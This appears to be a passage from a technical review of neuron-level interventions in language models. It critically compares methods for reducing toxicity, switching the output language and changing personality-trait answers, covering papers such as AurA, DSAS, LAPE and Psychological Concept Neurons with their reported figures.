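The concept set came from Jigsaw, a collection of Wikipedia comments that people have labeled as toxic or not. Suau and colleagues tested seven base models with 1.5 to 40 billion parameters, plus a version of Falcon-7B trained to follow instructions. Their main benchmark was RealToxicityPrompts, a set of sentence openings. They sampled 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each of 5,000 prompts and used a classifier to identify the toxic ones. The score is the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation. A second benchmark, HONEST, counts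 hurtful completions.

For zeroing, "Whispering Experts" sweeps k, the number of neurons set to zero, and reports the lowest toxicity achieved with a perplexity increase of less than 2. AurA has no hyperparameter to sweep.

| Model | Toxicity, unmodified | Toxicity, zeroing | Toxicity, AurA | Perplexity change, zeroing | Perplexity change, AurA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.382 | 0.348 | 0.289 | −0.17 | −0.96 |
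| Falcon-7B | 0.382 | 0.346 | 0.180 | −0.01 | +0.52 |
| Falcon-40B | 0.395 | 0.389 | 0.243 | −0.01 | +0.24 |
| MPT-7B | 0.333 | 0.290 | 0.187 | +0.06 | +0.34 |
| MPT-30B | 0.392 | 0.341 | 0.240 | +0.06 | +0.26 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.379 | 0.131 | 0.218 | +1.94 | +1.98 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.380 | 0.103 | 0.173 | +0.54 | +0.72 |

AurA reduces toxicity in all seven models. The best-known figure is for Mistral-7B, a 2.2-fold drop for 0.72 points of perplexity.

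In most models, the drop is larger on non-toxic prompts than on toxic ones. On Mistral, it is 3.2-fold for non-toxic prompts and 1.5-fold for toxic ones. Part of this gap arises because the score measures the chance that at least one of 25 continuations is toxic. If each continuation has a 5 percent chance of being toxic, the score is 72 percent, and halving that chance only lowers the score to 47 percent. If each has a 1 percent chance, halving it nearly halves the score.

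The classifier is another reason for caution because it was trained on Jigsaw comments, the same source as the concept set. The classifier and the selected neurons may therefore both rely heavily on swear words to detect toxicity. To address this, Suau and colleagues also asked people to compare 100 pairs of continuations for each model. On average, the annotators found AurA's version less toxic in 35 percent of pairs and the original less toxic in 14 percent. They found AurA's version less coherent in 32 percent of pairs and more coherent in 14 percent. For Llama 2, the coherence figures were 50 and 7 percent.

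The effect on other abilities is similarly mixed. The average over five zero-shot tasks, which test common sense and general knowledge without examples, falls by at most 2.4 points. Scores on TriviaQA, a quiz of factual questions, fall much more, from 38.2 to 22.7 percent for Falcon-7B and from 27.5 to 18.1 percent for MPT-7B. Gains on TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, offset part of this loss in the average. Some of the TriviaQA drop comes from the scoring method, because the damped model tends to reply in a full sentence ("The Orioles come from Baltimore") when the expected answer is one word. Falcon-7B is still about 9 points down when such answers are counted as correct.

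AurA's results on the instruction-following model show how much the method depends on the concept set. Suau and colleagues put hostile instructions in front of the prompts, and AurA halved the resulting toxicity on average. With "Complete the text, but don't say anything nice", the toxicity score fell from 0.684 to 0.272. When they asked instead for what a "combative, unethical, and foolish person" might say, it fell only from 0.767 to 0.697. They suggest that the Jigsaw comments don't capture being unethical or foolish, so the ranking would have missed the relevant neurons.

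### Where zeroing did better

Suau and colleagues present damping as an improvement over zeroing, and it clearly is for five of the seven models, where zeroing hardly works at any k. But zeroing did better on Mistral-7B, the model behind AurA's headline figure. It cut toxicity 3.7-fold, compared with 2.2-fold for AurA, with a smaller rise in perplexity and nearly the same zero-shot average (56.9 against AurA's 57.2). The best constant factor they found for Mistral was 0, which is the same as zeroing.

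On Llama 2, zeroing also reduced toxicity more than AurA did, 2.9-fold against 1.7-fold, at practically the same perplexity. But zeroing lowered the zero-shot average by 4 points and the TriviaQA score from 49.0 to 31.8 percent, while AurA kept TriviaQA at 46.4 percent.

Suau and colleagues chose k by its results on RealToxicityPrompts, which was also the test, so zeroing had an advantage. This can't explain much of the gap, because tuning one parameter leaves little room for overfitting to 5,000 prompts, and zeroing also scored better than AurA on HONEST for both models.

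So the results support the narrower claim that AurA gives a decent reduction in toxicity on every model without tuning. How useful it is to avoid tuning depends on how much compute it takes to find k. Testing each value takes 125,000 short continuations at the scale of this benchmark, and searching over a damping factor as well multiplies that. But a developer needs to search only once per model and could use fewer prompts. For someone about to serve an edited Mistral to many users, a sweep over k would have been worthwhile. On MPT-7B, too, a tuned constant factor reduced toxicity more than AurA did (2.3-fold against 1.8-fold), though it raised perplexity more.

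The two exceptions are the only models of the seven with gated neurons, which have since become common. Suau and colleagues point to this difference but don't explain it. One possible factor is that they score and scale a gated neuron's two inputs separately, although the activation is the product of the two. If both inputs have an AUROC of 0.8, AurA multiplies each by 0.4, and for positive inputs the activation falls to at most 0.16 of its former value. If only one scores well, the activation falls to about 0.4 of its former value. Neither input's AUROC measures how well the neuron's activation detects toxicity. Zeroing avoids part of this problem, because setting either input to zero makes the activation zero.

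The 2022 remark thus holds for the kind of model it was about. Zeroing the toxicity neurons reduces toxicity 1.1-fold in GPT-2 XL, and it would be wrong to generalize from that to Mistral.

### Do toxicity detectors produce toxicity?

Suau and colleagues also halved the activations of randomly chosen units in MPT-7B, in five runs. Perplexity rose, and toxicity stayed almost the same. They conclude that the units their method selected are "toxicity-generating neurons".

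This is better evidence than the random sets of 2022 because it uses a whole benchmark instead of two prompts. It rules out the idea that damping any few thousand units makes a model more polite. Like those sets, though, it doesn't equalize the size of the intervention. Damping removes a fraction of each unit's contribution, and units with a high AUROC are by definition more active on toxic text than on other text. Halving them therefore changes the stream most where the text is toxic, regardless of what their output weights promote. A stricter control would use units that match the selected ones in activity on toxic text but are just as active on other text.

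Even with a perfect control, a drop in toxicity after damping would have two possible explanations. The neurons may produce the toxicity themselves by promoting insults directly through their output weights. Or they may only detect that the text so far is hostile, and later layers may use this signal to predict more hostile text.

AurA disrupts the model's handling of toxic text in particular. Llama 2's perplexity on Jigsaw's toxic comments rises from 57 to about 3,850, while on Wikipedia it rises by 2. The other models show smaller changes in the same direction, with Mistral going from 168 to 299. Suau and colleagues take this as a success, since the edited model assigns toxic text a lower probability. But the model has also become worse at predicting text that a user might well paste into a prompt. Both explanations predict this result, so it isn't evidence for one over the other.

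*Redefining Experts* (Shaik, Mazhar and colleagues, 2025) objects to the whole approach, arguing that earlier work conflates neurons that detect toxicity with neurons that generate it, and that intervening on neurons is unstable and often damages the model's language. Its alternative, EigenShift, leaves the neurons alone and decomposes the model's final output layer, whose components connect directly to the words the model writes. That is a sensible place to look for generation, but the objection goes too far if it implies that detection is useless for choosing neurons. On MPT-7B, damping the neurons that AurA damps most reduced toxicity, while damping random neurons didn't.

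### Deciding at each token

AurA dampens neurons by the same factors whether or not the text is toxic. This has no effect when a neuron is inactive, but it weakens a polysemantic neuron's response to unrelated concepts as well as to toxicity. Suau and colleagues speculated in 2024 that intervening only when the concept is present would preserve more of the model's abilities.

Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, built such a system, which they call DSAS. It needs an existing steering method that turns an activation vector t into a steered vector T(t). In each layer, a small classifier reads t and returns a number g between 0 and 1 for how toxic it looks. The layer then passes on

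(1 − g) · t + g · T(t)

At a token with g = 0.9 the model gets 90 percent of the intervention, and at one with g = 0.05 it gets almost none. The classifier learns from only 32 toxic and 32 non-toxic sentences. It sets only the strength of the steering and doesn't select neurons. A separate method sets the direction, so the units that detect toxicity need not be the ones that produce it.

DSAS lowered toxicity in all nine combinations of three steering methods and three models from the Qwen and Gemma families. For each combination, toxicity was measured as the lowest level reached while perplexity rose by at most 5 percent and the score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, fell by at most 3 percent. In the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5, 25.5 percent of continuations were toxic without steering. Adding the average difference between non-toxic and toxic activations reduced this to 13.7 percent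 alone and 8.6 percent with DSAS. *LinEAS* (2025), which learns a scale and a shift for each activation, reduced it to 9.8 percent alone and 4.0 percent with DSAS.

The classifier is only moderately precise. Within toxic posts, it ranks a token that people marked as toxic above an unmarked one 70 to 76 percent of the time. This seems to be enough, perhaps because its mistakes do little harm. When Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues added heavy noise to the training data, the classifier's output moved to around 0.5 everywhere, and the system behaved like ordinary steering at half strength.

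AurA isn't among the methods in their main comparison, but its results on both Mistral-7B and Llama 2 would have exceeded the budget. Its 0.72-point increase on Mistral-7B is a 12 percent rise in perplexity, and the rise on Llama 2 is 33 percent.

*GAPS* (Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing AurA's fixed choice of neurons. Its "neurons" are the coordinates of the residual stream after one layer, and its steering vector is the mean difference between desired and undesired examples. It adds two filters to either DSAS or CAST, an earlier on-off method. These filters determine which coordinates the vector may change.

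The first filter is fixed in advance, like AurA's selection. It keeps a coordinate only if its AUROC differs from 0.5 by more than seven times the amount expected from chance. With 700 examples of each kind, the AUROC must be below 0.39 or above 0.61. Unlike AurA, the filter keeps coordinates whose values fall on toxic text as well as those whose values rise.

The second filter selects which coordinates to steer at each token. It models each coordinate's values on toxic and non-toxic examples as two bell curves, and steers the coordinate only if its current value is more likely under the toxic one. If the curves are equally wide, with averages of 3 for toxic examples and 1 for non-toxic ones, the filter steers the coordinate at 2.6 but not at 1.4.

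Fereidouni and colleagues compared the filters in eight settings, which combined two models, two underlying methods, and two tasks. With the same budget as for DSAS, the token-by-token filter did better than the fixed one in seven of them. In Gemma-3, 6.52 percent of continuations were toxic without steering, 3.52 percent with DSAS, 2.06 percent with the fixed filter, 1.26 percent with the token-by-token filter, and 0.48 percent with both filters. They tuned the fixed filter's threshold on this setting, but every threshold they tried gave 0.70 percent or less when both filters were used. These rates count individual continuations, so they aren't comparable with AurA's scores, which count prompts with at least one toxic continuation in 25.

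This suggests that a fixed selection by AUROC misses a good deal of possible improvement, but it doesn't directly show that AurA performs worse. AurA scales feed-forward units in every layer, whereas the fixed filter limits a vector added in one place. The comparison also can't show whether a feed-forward neuron that detects toxicity promotes it, because a coordinate of the residual stream has no separate input and output weights. Fereidouni and colleagues therefore measure and change the same quantity.

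Their second task was to remove seven ordinary concepts, such as football and balloons, using sentences from the dataset behind the "bird" units. In Gemma-3, the fixed filter worsened the results with both underlying methods. Even the best combination in any setting left the concept appearing, on average, 46 percent as often as without steering. The AurA paper says the method should work for any concept that a set of sentences can represent, but it tests only toxicity.

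## Language neurons: switching the output language

The concept can also be a language. Texts in each language are easy to collect, and a program such as fastText can identify the language of the output, so researchers can count successes over many samples. A reliable method would also be useful, since many models sometimes reply in English to people who write in other languages.

### Two ways to find language neurons

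Most work on language neurons uses one of two selectors from 2024. In *On the Multilingual Ability of Decoder-based Pre-trained Language Models*, Kojima, Okimura and colleagues (2024) adapted the AP ranking of Suau and colleagues. Their positive texts are in the target language and their negative texts are in five other languages, with 500 texts per language. They rank the same broad group of units as Suau and colleagues, including attention coordinates, but average each unit's activation over the text instead of taking the maximum.

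Kojima and colleagues also select units from both ends of the ranking, the top 1,000 and the bottom 1,000. A unit whose activation is always lower on French than on other text separates the two groups perfectly, but it gets the lowest possible average precision (AP), about 0.09 when one text in six is positive. A unit that responds at random gets about 0.17. The researchers clamp each selected unit to its median activation on the target language, which for the bottom units typically means holding the activation low or negative.

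Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, introduced the other selector, LAPE (language activation probability entropy). It measures how often a feed-forward neuron is active, ignoring how strongly. For each language, they compute the share of tokens on which the neuron's activation is above zero. They divide these shares by their sum, so that they add up to 1, and compute the entropy

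LAPE = −Σ p_k · ln p_k, over all languages k

The entropy is 0 for a neuron that is active in only one language and highest for a neuron that is equally active in all languages. With three languages, the maximum is ln 3, or about 1.10.

| Neuron | French tokens | Spanish tokens | Chinese tokens | Normalised shares | LAPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 5% | 5% | 0.86, 0.07, 0.07 | 0.51 |
| B | 60% | 60% | 5% | 0.48, 0.48, 0.04 | 0.83 |
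| C | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1.10 |
| D | 0.6% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.86, 0.07, 0.07 | 0.51 |

Neuron A is a French neuron, and neuron C is not specific to any language. Neuron D gets the same score as A although it is almost never active, so Tang and colleagues add a threshold. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, a neuron must be active on more than 51.5 percent of the tokens in at least one language. They keep the 1 percent of all neurons with the lowest entropy.

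With more languages, LAPE misses neurons that are active in every language except French, because their entropy is close to the maximum. Kojima and colleagues would find these neurons at the bottom of their ranking. For gated neurons, LAPE checks only the input that passes through the nonlinear function, so it can count a neuron as active even when its full activation is negative.

### The first demonstrations

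Kojima and colleagues had three families of models generate text from an empty prompt, 100 times for each of six languages. The table gives the percentage of texts in the target language, averaged over the six languages.

| Model | No intervention | Top 1,000 | Bottom 1,000 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGLM 564M | 9.3 | 80.3 | 38.5 | 88.3 |
| BLOOM 1.7B | 12.3 | 55.0 | 59.5 | 92.7 |
| Llama 2 7B | 14.5 | 15.3 | 20.5 | 35.7 |

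In the two multilingual models, clamping both groups nearly always switches the language, but the top detectors don't always cause the switch. Clamping BLOOM's top 1,000 units for Chinese lowered the share of Chinese texts from 6 to 1 percent, while clamping the bottom 1,000 raised it to 89 percent. A researcher following the original method and keeping only the top units would have concluded that BLOOM's Chinese detectors don't produce Chinese.

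Kojima and colleagues also asked the models to translate English sentences into "a target language" without naming the language. With the clamp, Llama 2 7B translated news and encyclopedia sentences into the intended language 58 to 77 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent or less without it. Its French BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100, rose from 4.1 to 21.5. XGLM and BLOOM switched less often and rarely produced a translation. XGLM tended to write the word "Deutsch" when its German units were clamped.

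Tang and colleagues first tested the effect of zeroing language neurons by having GPT-4 rate the large Llama 2 model's answers from 1 to 10. Zeroing the Chinese neurons lowered the score for Chinese answers from 4.30 to 2.46, while zeroing random neurons lowered it only to 4.18. Zeroing one language's neurons also lowered scores in related languages. Spanish answers fell from 3.51 to 2.01 without the Spanish neurons and to 2.29 without the French ones.

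They then raised each language's neurons to their average activation on text in that language while the model answered questions in it. The share of Indonesian questions that the model answered in Indonesian rose from 40 to 99 percent, and the shares for the other five languages rose to between 90 and 100 percent. Answer quality changed little. They give one example of switching between languages. After they turned the Spanish neurons off and the Chinese neurons on, the model answered a Spanish question in fluent Chinese, though the answer begins with the English word "Time".

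Both papers found language neurons mainly in the first and last few layers. Tang and colleagues suggest that the early layers convert text from different languages into a common representation and the last layers convert it back. If so, the early neurons would mostly help process input in a language and the late ones would mostly help produce output in it, and ranking neurons by their responses to input would mix the two. Rahmanisa, Andrylie and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons*, found some support for this when they steered one layer at a time in the 26-layer Gemma 2 2B. The shift towards the target language was largest at layer 19 and smallest at layer 10. Steering the first few layers had some effect, but less than steering the later ones.

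### When the prompt names the language

These demonstrations used base models, and most did not specify the output language in the prompt, although a user who wants German can ask for it. Kojima and colleagues tested prompts that named the language on Llama 2 7B, and clamping then had little effect on the output language. When the prompt asked for German, clamping the Spanish, French, Japanese or Chinese units produced those languages at most 3 percent of the time. Clamping the German units raised the share of German output from 96 to 99 percent but lowered the BLEU score from 32.8 to 24.4.

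In one exception, clamping the Chinese units produced Chinese 96 percent of the time when the prompt asked for Japanese. Kojima and colleagues point out that the two languages share many characters and that their units overlap unusually often in this model. Some "language neurons" may therefore detect a writing system. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) makes the stronger claim in its title, and calls the units that LAPE finds "language-associated" rather than language-specific.

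Rahmanisa and colleagues tested six models with prompts that did or did not name the target language. They selected neurons with LAPE and clamped each one to its highest sentence-average activation in that language. When the prompt didn't name the language, the clamp raised the 7-billion-parameter SeaLLMs model's BLEU score for Indonesian from 0.5 to 26.9. But naming Indonesian in the prompt gave 30.0 without the clamp and 30.6 with it. In Gemma 2 9B, the clamp lowered the score for French from 41.9 to 37.7 when the prompt named the language.

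Xie, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested this situation most thoroughly, in *Can Language Neuron Intervention Reduce Non-Target Language Output?* They used four models trained to follow instructions, told them which of six languages to use, and had them answer questions and summarize news articles. They selected and clamped units as Kojima and colleagues had. These are some of their results, including the extremes.

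| Model | Task | Wrong language before | Wrong language after |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ 7B | Japanese questions | 72% | 25% |
| BLOOMZ 7B | Japanese summaries | 85% | 46% |
| Llama 2 Chat 7B | Chinese questions | 43% | 30% |
| Llama 2 Chat 7B | Japanese summaries | 100% | 98% |
| Llama 2 Chat 13B | Chinese summaries | 18% | 31% |
| BLOOMZ 7B | Indonesian summaries | 13% | 34% |

Xie and colleagues report an average reduction of 0.83 percent in wrong-language output. The 48 changes they list average about 2.5 percentage points, so they must have calculated the 0.83 figure another way. BLOOMZ's two Japanese results account for most of those 2.5 points, and without them the average is 0.8. The clamp reduced wrong-language output by an average of 4.5 points on questions and 0.5 on summaries.

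This is partly because some models rarely used the wrong language to begin with. Llama 3 8B, the newest of the four, did so in at most 3 percent of cases, except in Chinese and on the Japanese questions. That explanation doesn't apply to Llama 2 Chat 7B, which wrote all its Japanese summaries in the wrong language without the clamp and 98 percent with it.

### More likely, but seldom first

To find out why the clamp fails, Xie and colleagues looked at the 20 most likely tokens at each step of generation, counting how many belonged to the target language and noting the rank of the highest one. For Llama 2 Chat 7B's Japanese summaries, the clamp usually moved Japanese tokens up the list but seldom to first place, and the model always wrote the top-ranked token.

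Suppose the most likely English token has a probability of 0.90 and the most likely Japanese token 0.02, so the odds are 45 to 1 in favor of English. If the clamp raises the Japanese token's logit by 3 relative to the English one, the odds fall twentyfold, to about 2.2 to 1, but under greedy decoding the model still writes the English token every time.

This also explains how Rahmanisa and colleagues can report that amplifying language neurons succeeds more than 90 percent of the time on average, which seems to contradict Xie and colleagues' result. Rahmanisa and colleagues count a success whenever the answer in the target language becomes more likely relative to the answer in the original language, by any amount. They would count the token in the example as a success, while Xie and colleagues would count it as a failure. So the neurons do promote the language, but often too weakly to change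 what the model writes.

Xie and colleagues suggest that sampling might help because it can select lower-ranked tokens. But Kojima and colleagues also took the most likely token in their translation test, where the clamp often worked. The difference may be how strongly the rest of the model already favors one language. An instruction to translate into an unnamed language leaves the output language fairly open, while a chat model trained mostly on English may favor English by a wide margin. Xie and colleagues also tried zeroing the English units while raising those of the target language, excluding units shared by both languages, but this did not consistently improve the results.

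Their other diagnosis is that the clamp changes the content along with the language. They compared answers before and after the clamp with BLEURT, a learned measure of similarity in meaning, and more than 90 percent met their cut-off for a substantial change. For Llama 3's answers to Japanese questions, 19 percent moved closer to the reference answer and 18 percent moved further away, even though 84 percent stayed in the same language. Overwriting any 2,000 units might reword many answers, so a comparison with random units would show how much of this is specific to language neurons. In one of Kojima and colleagues' free texts, XGLM listed South American countries over and over with the Spanish units clamped, which suggests a link between these units and content.

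Xie and colleagues chose the AP selector after comparing it with LAPE, but the comparison is weak because they ran it on Llama 2 Chat 7B's summaries, where both selectors had little effect. AP corrected the language of 1.6 percent of Japanese outputs and LAPE 0.1 percent. LAPE might have done better on a task where steering could change more of the outputs.

### What counts as switching a neuron off

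In *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer*, Mondal, Sen and colleagues (2025) tested whether language neurons can also help a model do a task in a language it knows less well. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Nemo 12B on English examples of a task, then tested them in other languages while overwriting the neurons of the test language. The tasks were XNLI, which involves deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and XQuAD, which involves answering questions about a passage.

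Holding LAPE neurons at their average activation brought no useful gain in Llama's accuracy on XNLI, which went from 80.5 to 79.5 percent in Vietnamese, from 75.0 to 75.2 in Hindi and from 70.0 to 70.4 in Urdu. On XQuAD in Chinese, the share of exactly correct answers fell from 56 to 10 percent with LAPE but rose to 61 percent with a selector that counts how often a neuron exceeds a high percentile of its activations. The two selectors picked largely different neurons, although both are meant to find those specific to Chinese.

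Fine-tuning only the language neurons in the feed-forward layers didn't help either, and fine-tuning random neurons gave similar results. Mondal and colleagues also trained the attention layers in these runs, and that training alone may have been enough to learn the task, whichever neurons they chose.

They also question whether setting a neuron to zero turns it off. In Llama, zeroing the LAPE neurons for Vietnamese lowered the share of exact answers on XQuAD from 41 to 32 percent, while setting them to the 10th percentile of their activations lowered it to 10 percent. They conclude that the 10th percentile is closer to "off" than zero is. For Hindi, though, zeroing the neurons reduced performance more than setting them to the 10th percentile did.

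The clearest support for their point comes from Rahmanisa and colleagues, who gave Gemma 2 2B unfinished Indonesian sentences and set its English neurons to zero. In every case, this made English answers more likely relative to Indonesian ones, the opposite of the intended effect. When they set the neurons to their 10th-percentile values instead, English became relatively more likely in only 10 percent of cases. This is probably because the model's activation function returns small negative values for negative inputs. The English neurons would then be slightly negative on Indonesian text, so setting them to zero would raise them and add some English.

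Zero still has a clear meaning, because a neuron set to zero adds nothing to the residual stream. At the 10th percentile, a neuron may push in the opposite direction, and the damage may have little to do with losing a language. With Mondal and colleagues' own selector, the 10th-percentile setting reduced Mistral Nemo's exact answers to 0 percent in all three languages, while zeroing left them within 5 points of normal. A better value for "off" would be the neuron's usual activation on text in other languages, since the model produces that value when the language is absent.

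### Rescaling instead of overwriting

Clamping a neuron also erases any other information its activation carries. *Cross-Lingual Activation Steering for Multilingual Language Models* (Pokharel, Agrawal and Nagar, 2026) introduces CLAS, a method that multiplies activations instead. CLAS uses 100 parallel passages in 12 languages to classify each feed-forward neuron as active in one language, several or all, based on its average activation. In about six late layers, it then multiplies the activation of each language-specific neuron by 1 + α and that of each shared neuron by 1 − λ, where λ is the number of language-specific neurons divided by the number of shared ones.

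With α = 0.5, a language-specific neuron's activation of 4 becomes 6, and an activation of 0 stays 0. A clamp would set both to the same value. If a layer has 5 language-specific neurons for every 100 shared ones, λ is 0.05, so the shared neurons lose 5 percent of their activation.

Pokharel and colleagues tested CLAS on five benchmarks, and it improved the average score on each one in both Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Llama's accuracy on XStoryCloze, a test of choosing the right ending to a short story, rose from 83.4 to 85.6 percent. Its word-overlap score on XQuAD rose from 26.9 to 32.1. For comparison, they also used Mondal and colleagues' method of clamping neurons to their averages, which left Llama's XQuAD score almost unchanged and cut Qwen's from 32.7 to 21.8.

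These gains are better evidence for rescaling than for language neurons. On both XStoryCloze and XQuAD, the models did best with α = −1, which switches off the neurons for the test language by setting them to zero. On other tasks, a positive α worked best, and Pokharel and colleagues chose α separately for each task. They measured task performance, not output language, so their results don't conflict with those of Xie and colleagues.

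Some of the XQuAD gain may also come from shorter answers. In one German example, the unmodified model gives the right name and then keeps writing, while the steered model gives the name and stops. Extra words lower the score, so stopping earlier raises it even if the model is no better at German.

### Scoring what a unit writes

All these selectors pick units that respond to a language. Neural FOXP2 (Saha, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) also tests whether a unit promotes the language. Its units are learned features of the residual stream, similar to those of a sparse autoencoder. For each feature, the researchers compute a selectivity score from its activations on matched English and Hindi sentences. They then raise the feature slightly and measure how much this increases the probability of Hindi tokens relative to English ones over the first three steps. The final score is the product of the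 two numbers, with negative values set to zero, so even a feature that detects Hindi perfectly scores 0 if it doesn't promote Hindi.

The method steers the top features along the main directions in which they differ between the two languages, and also subtracts a direction associated with English. In Llama 3 8B, this raised a language-identification score for Hindi from 0.12 to 0.81 on a mix of neutral prompts and tasks. Applying the same edit to an equal number of random features gave a score of only 0.16, and editing the chosen features in the wrong layers gave 0.28. Results for Spanish were very similar.

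The random control makes this stronger evidence than most of the earlier demonstrations, but only a comparison with features chosen by selectivity alone could show that testing for promotion made the difference. The method's advantage over a simple request is also uncertain. Telling the model to answer in Hindi raised the score only to 0.36, whereas the Llama 3 chat model in Xie and colleagues' tests almost always used Hindi when told to. The overall task score in the main results falls by 0.01, although the abstract reports that Hindi and Spanish performance improves across four kinds of task.

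Andrylie and colleagues used LAPE alone to find language-specific SAE features, but with stricter conditions. A feature had to be active on more than 10 percent of the tokens and in at least 98 percent of the texts in its language, and less than half as often in any other language. Only 540 of about two million features in Llama 3.2 1B passed, mostly in the middle and late layers. Counting how often these features were active identified a text's language about as accurately as fastText. To see which tokens each feature promotes, they multiplied its output direction by the model's vocabulary vectors. Features in shallow layers tended to favor generic tokens, often English ones, while those in deeper layers increasingly favored tokens of the language they detect. Adding the features could shift the model's output to the target language.

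A neuron can also be important for a language without detecting it. Tezuka and Inoue (2025), in *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis*, ranked feed-forward neurons by where their output moves the residual stream. For each layer, they computed the average state for a language such as Dutch and a shared average for Dutch and English. They took the state just before the feed-forward part, added one neuron's contribution, and measured whether the result was closer to one of these averages. In layers 1 to 20 of Llama 3 8B, they looked for neurons that move the state for Dutch text towards the shared average, and in layers 21 to 32 for neurons that move it back towards the Dutch average.

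The neurons that move text back towards a language are fairly specific to that language, especially the strongest ones, while those that move text towards the shared average mostly are not. For Dutch, Italian and Korean, the correlation ratio between the second group's activations and the language of the text was 0.05 or less, on a scale from 0 to 1. The top 1,000 neurons in this group were largely the same for Dutch and Italian.

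Yet when Tezuka and Inoue zeroed these early neurons, 0.2 percent of the total, the model did much worse on factual questions that it could previously answer reasonably well. Its average score fell from 0.64 to 0.23 in Dutch and from 0.64 to 0.15 in Italian. Zeroing 1,000 random neurons from the same layers lowered the score by at most 0.04 in any language. Selecting neurons by their activity in one language would miss most of these early neurons, even though the model needs them to answer the questions well.

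It is less certain that the damage comes from blocking a transfer into a shared representation. As with the earlier random controls, the two interventions probably differ in size, because the ranking favors neurons with a large effect on the residual stream. The hypothesis also suggests that scores should fall most for languages far from English, because their text has the furthest to move. Japanese and Korean are further from English than Dutch and Italian in the model's early layers, but their scores fell by only 0.15 and 0.06.

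## Personality neurons: moving a probe and moving an answer

When a clamp fails to change what a model writes, it may have left the model's internal representation of the concept unchanged, or it may have changed the representation without affecting the output. Harada and Hamada measured both the representation and the output in *Psychological Concept Neurons* (2026). Their concepts were the Big Five, a standard set of personality traits in psychology: Extraversion, Agreeableness, Conscientiousness, Negative Emotionality (often called neuroticism) and Open-Mindedness.

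Harada and Hamada used the 60 statements of a personality questionnaire by Soto and John (2017), *The Next Big Five Inventory (BFI-2)*, which has 12 for each trait. Llama 3 8B Instruct was prompted to name the trait each statement concerns, choosing from the five names. Harada and Hamada ranked feed-forward units by the AP of their activations at the last token of the prompt, with one trait's 12 statements as positives and the other 48 as negatives. By that token the model has processed the statement and is about to answer, so the ranking had a good chance of finding units that matter for the answer.

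### The probe and the answer

A linear probe classifies a model's activations by taking weighted sums of them. For each trait c, this one learns a vector w_c and a constant b_c. It then scores the residual stream r at the last token as

w_c · r + b_c

The probe's prediction is the trait with the highest score. Harada and Hamada trained probes for every layer, testing on each of the 60 statements after training on the other 59. In all the models they tried, accuracy rose steeply over the first fifth of the layers and stayed high through the last. As in Antverg and Belinkov's experiments, high accuracy shows that the model encodes the information but doesn't show that the model uses it.

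To turn a statement about one trait into one about another, they clamped each unit in the top 30 percent for the new trait to the 99th percentile of its activations on that trait's statements. With 12 statements, the 99th percentile is nearly the unit's highest activation on them. They could also clamp each unit in the top 30 percent for the original trait to the 1st percentile of its activations on other statements.

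They measured the targeted success rate, which is the share of trials in which the verdict becomes the intended trait, and spillover, which is the share in which it changes to a third trait. If 100 trials target Conscientiousness and 55 verdicts switch to it, 20 switch to other traits and 25 stay the same, the success rate is 55 percent and spillover is 20 percent.

The same two rates apply to the model's own one-word answer, so the probe and the answer are directly comparable.

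| Units clamped | Outcome measured | Targeted success |
|---|---|---|
| Top 30% in layer 16 | Probe at layer 16 | Over 80% for some traits |
| Top 30% in layer 16 | Model's answer | Close to zero |
| Top 30% in the whole model | Model's answer | Up to roughly 50% |

Raising the new trait's units shifted the probe's predictions to that trait with almost no spillover to others. Suppressing the original trait's units mostly scattered the predictions across the other traits, as expected, since suppression doesn't favor any particular replacement. Doing both worked best.

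Success in changing the answer depended much more on the trait. Extraversion was the easiest to induce. Agreeableness and Negative Emotionality could also be induced, but spillover to other traits was about as large as success, and many of the stray answers were "Extraversion". Answers changed little for Conscientiousness and Open-Mindedness.

### Why a probe is easier to move

The probe result follows partly from the method. The probe was trained on residual streams that already contained layer 16's output. On Extraversion statements, that output includes the high activations of the Extraversion units multiplied by their output weights. Clamping those units high reproduces this part of the pattern in exaggerated form, whatever their output weights promote. The probe's reading should then move toward Extraversion even if no later layer uses the pattern.

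*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) gives a more general reason why the effect on a probe can differ from the effect on an answer. A good probe gives more weight to coordinates that the concept shifts more, and less weight to coordinates that vary a lot for other reasons. If the coordinates vary independently, the best weight for each is its shift divided by its variance.

Suppose a trait shifts coordinate A by 4 and coordinate B by 1, and their usual standard deviations are 4 and 0.5. The probe's weights, each shift divided by the variance, are 4/16 = 0.25 for A and 1/0.25 = 4 for B. The full shift in A therefore adds 1 to the probe's score, and the full shift in B adds 4. An intervention that changed only B would produce 80 percent of the trait's full effect on the score, even if the rest of the model used only A.

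The model's answer also depends on the layers above 16, where attention can draw on the words of the statement again. Harada and Hamada suggest that other components dilute or counteract the clamp, though they didn't trace which ones. This is likely in this task, because the clamp has to make the model give a wrong answer while the prompt still contains the evidence for the right one.

### Sixty statements and half a model

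Llama 3 8B has about 459,000 feed-forward neurons, so the top 30 percent is about 138,000. When the intervention raises one trait's neurons and suppresses another's, it overwrites at least half of the neurons in the model, unless the two sets overlap more than chance would predict. Among the top 10 percent, they overlapped much less. The intervention therefore doesn't test whether a few good detectors can steer the model.

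Harada and Hamada also report no matched random control, which matters most for Extraversion. They attribute the drift toward it to its units overlapping more with those of other traits. But a model with so many neurons held at extreme values might tend to answer "Extraversion" whichever units are clamped. That would also explain why Extraversion was both the easiest trait to induce and the most common wrong answer. Clamping a random 30 percent of neurons would show how much of the 50 percent comes from this tendency.

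The samples are also small. Each trait has at most 48 statements from other traits to convert, so a success rate of 50 percent has a margin of error of about 14 points, even if the trials are independent. The same 60 statements served to rank the units, set the clamp levels, train the probe and test the intervention. This reuse probably makes both outcomes look better than they are, but it doesn't explain the gap between them.

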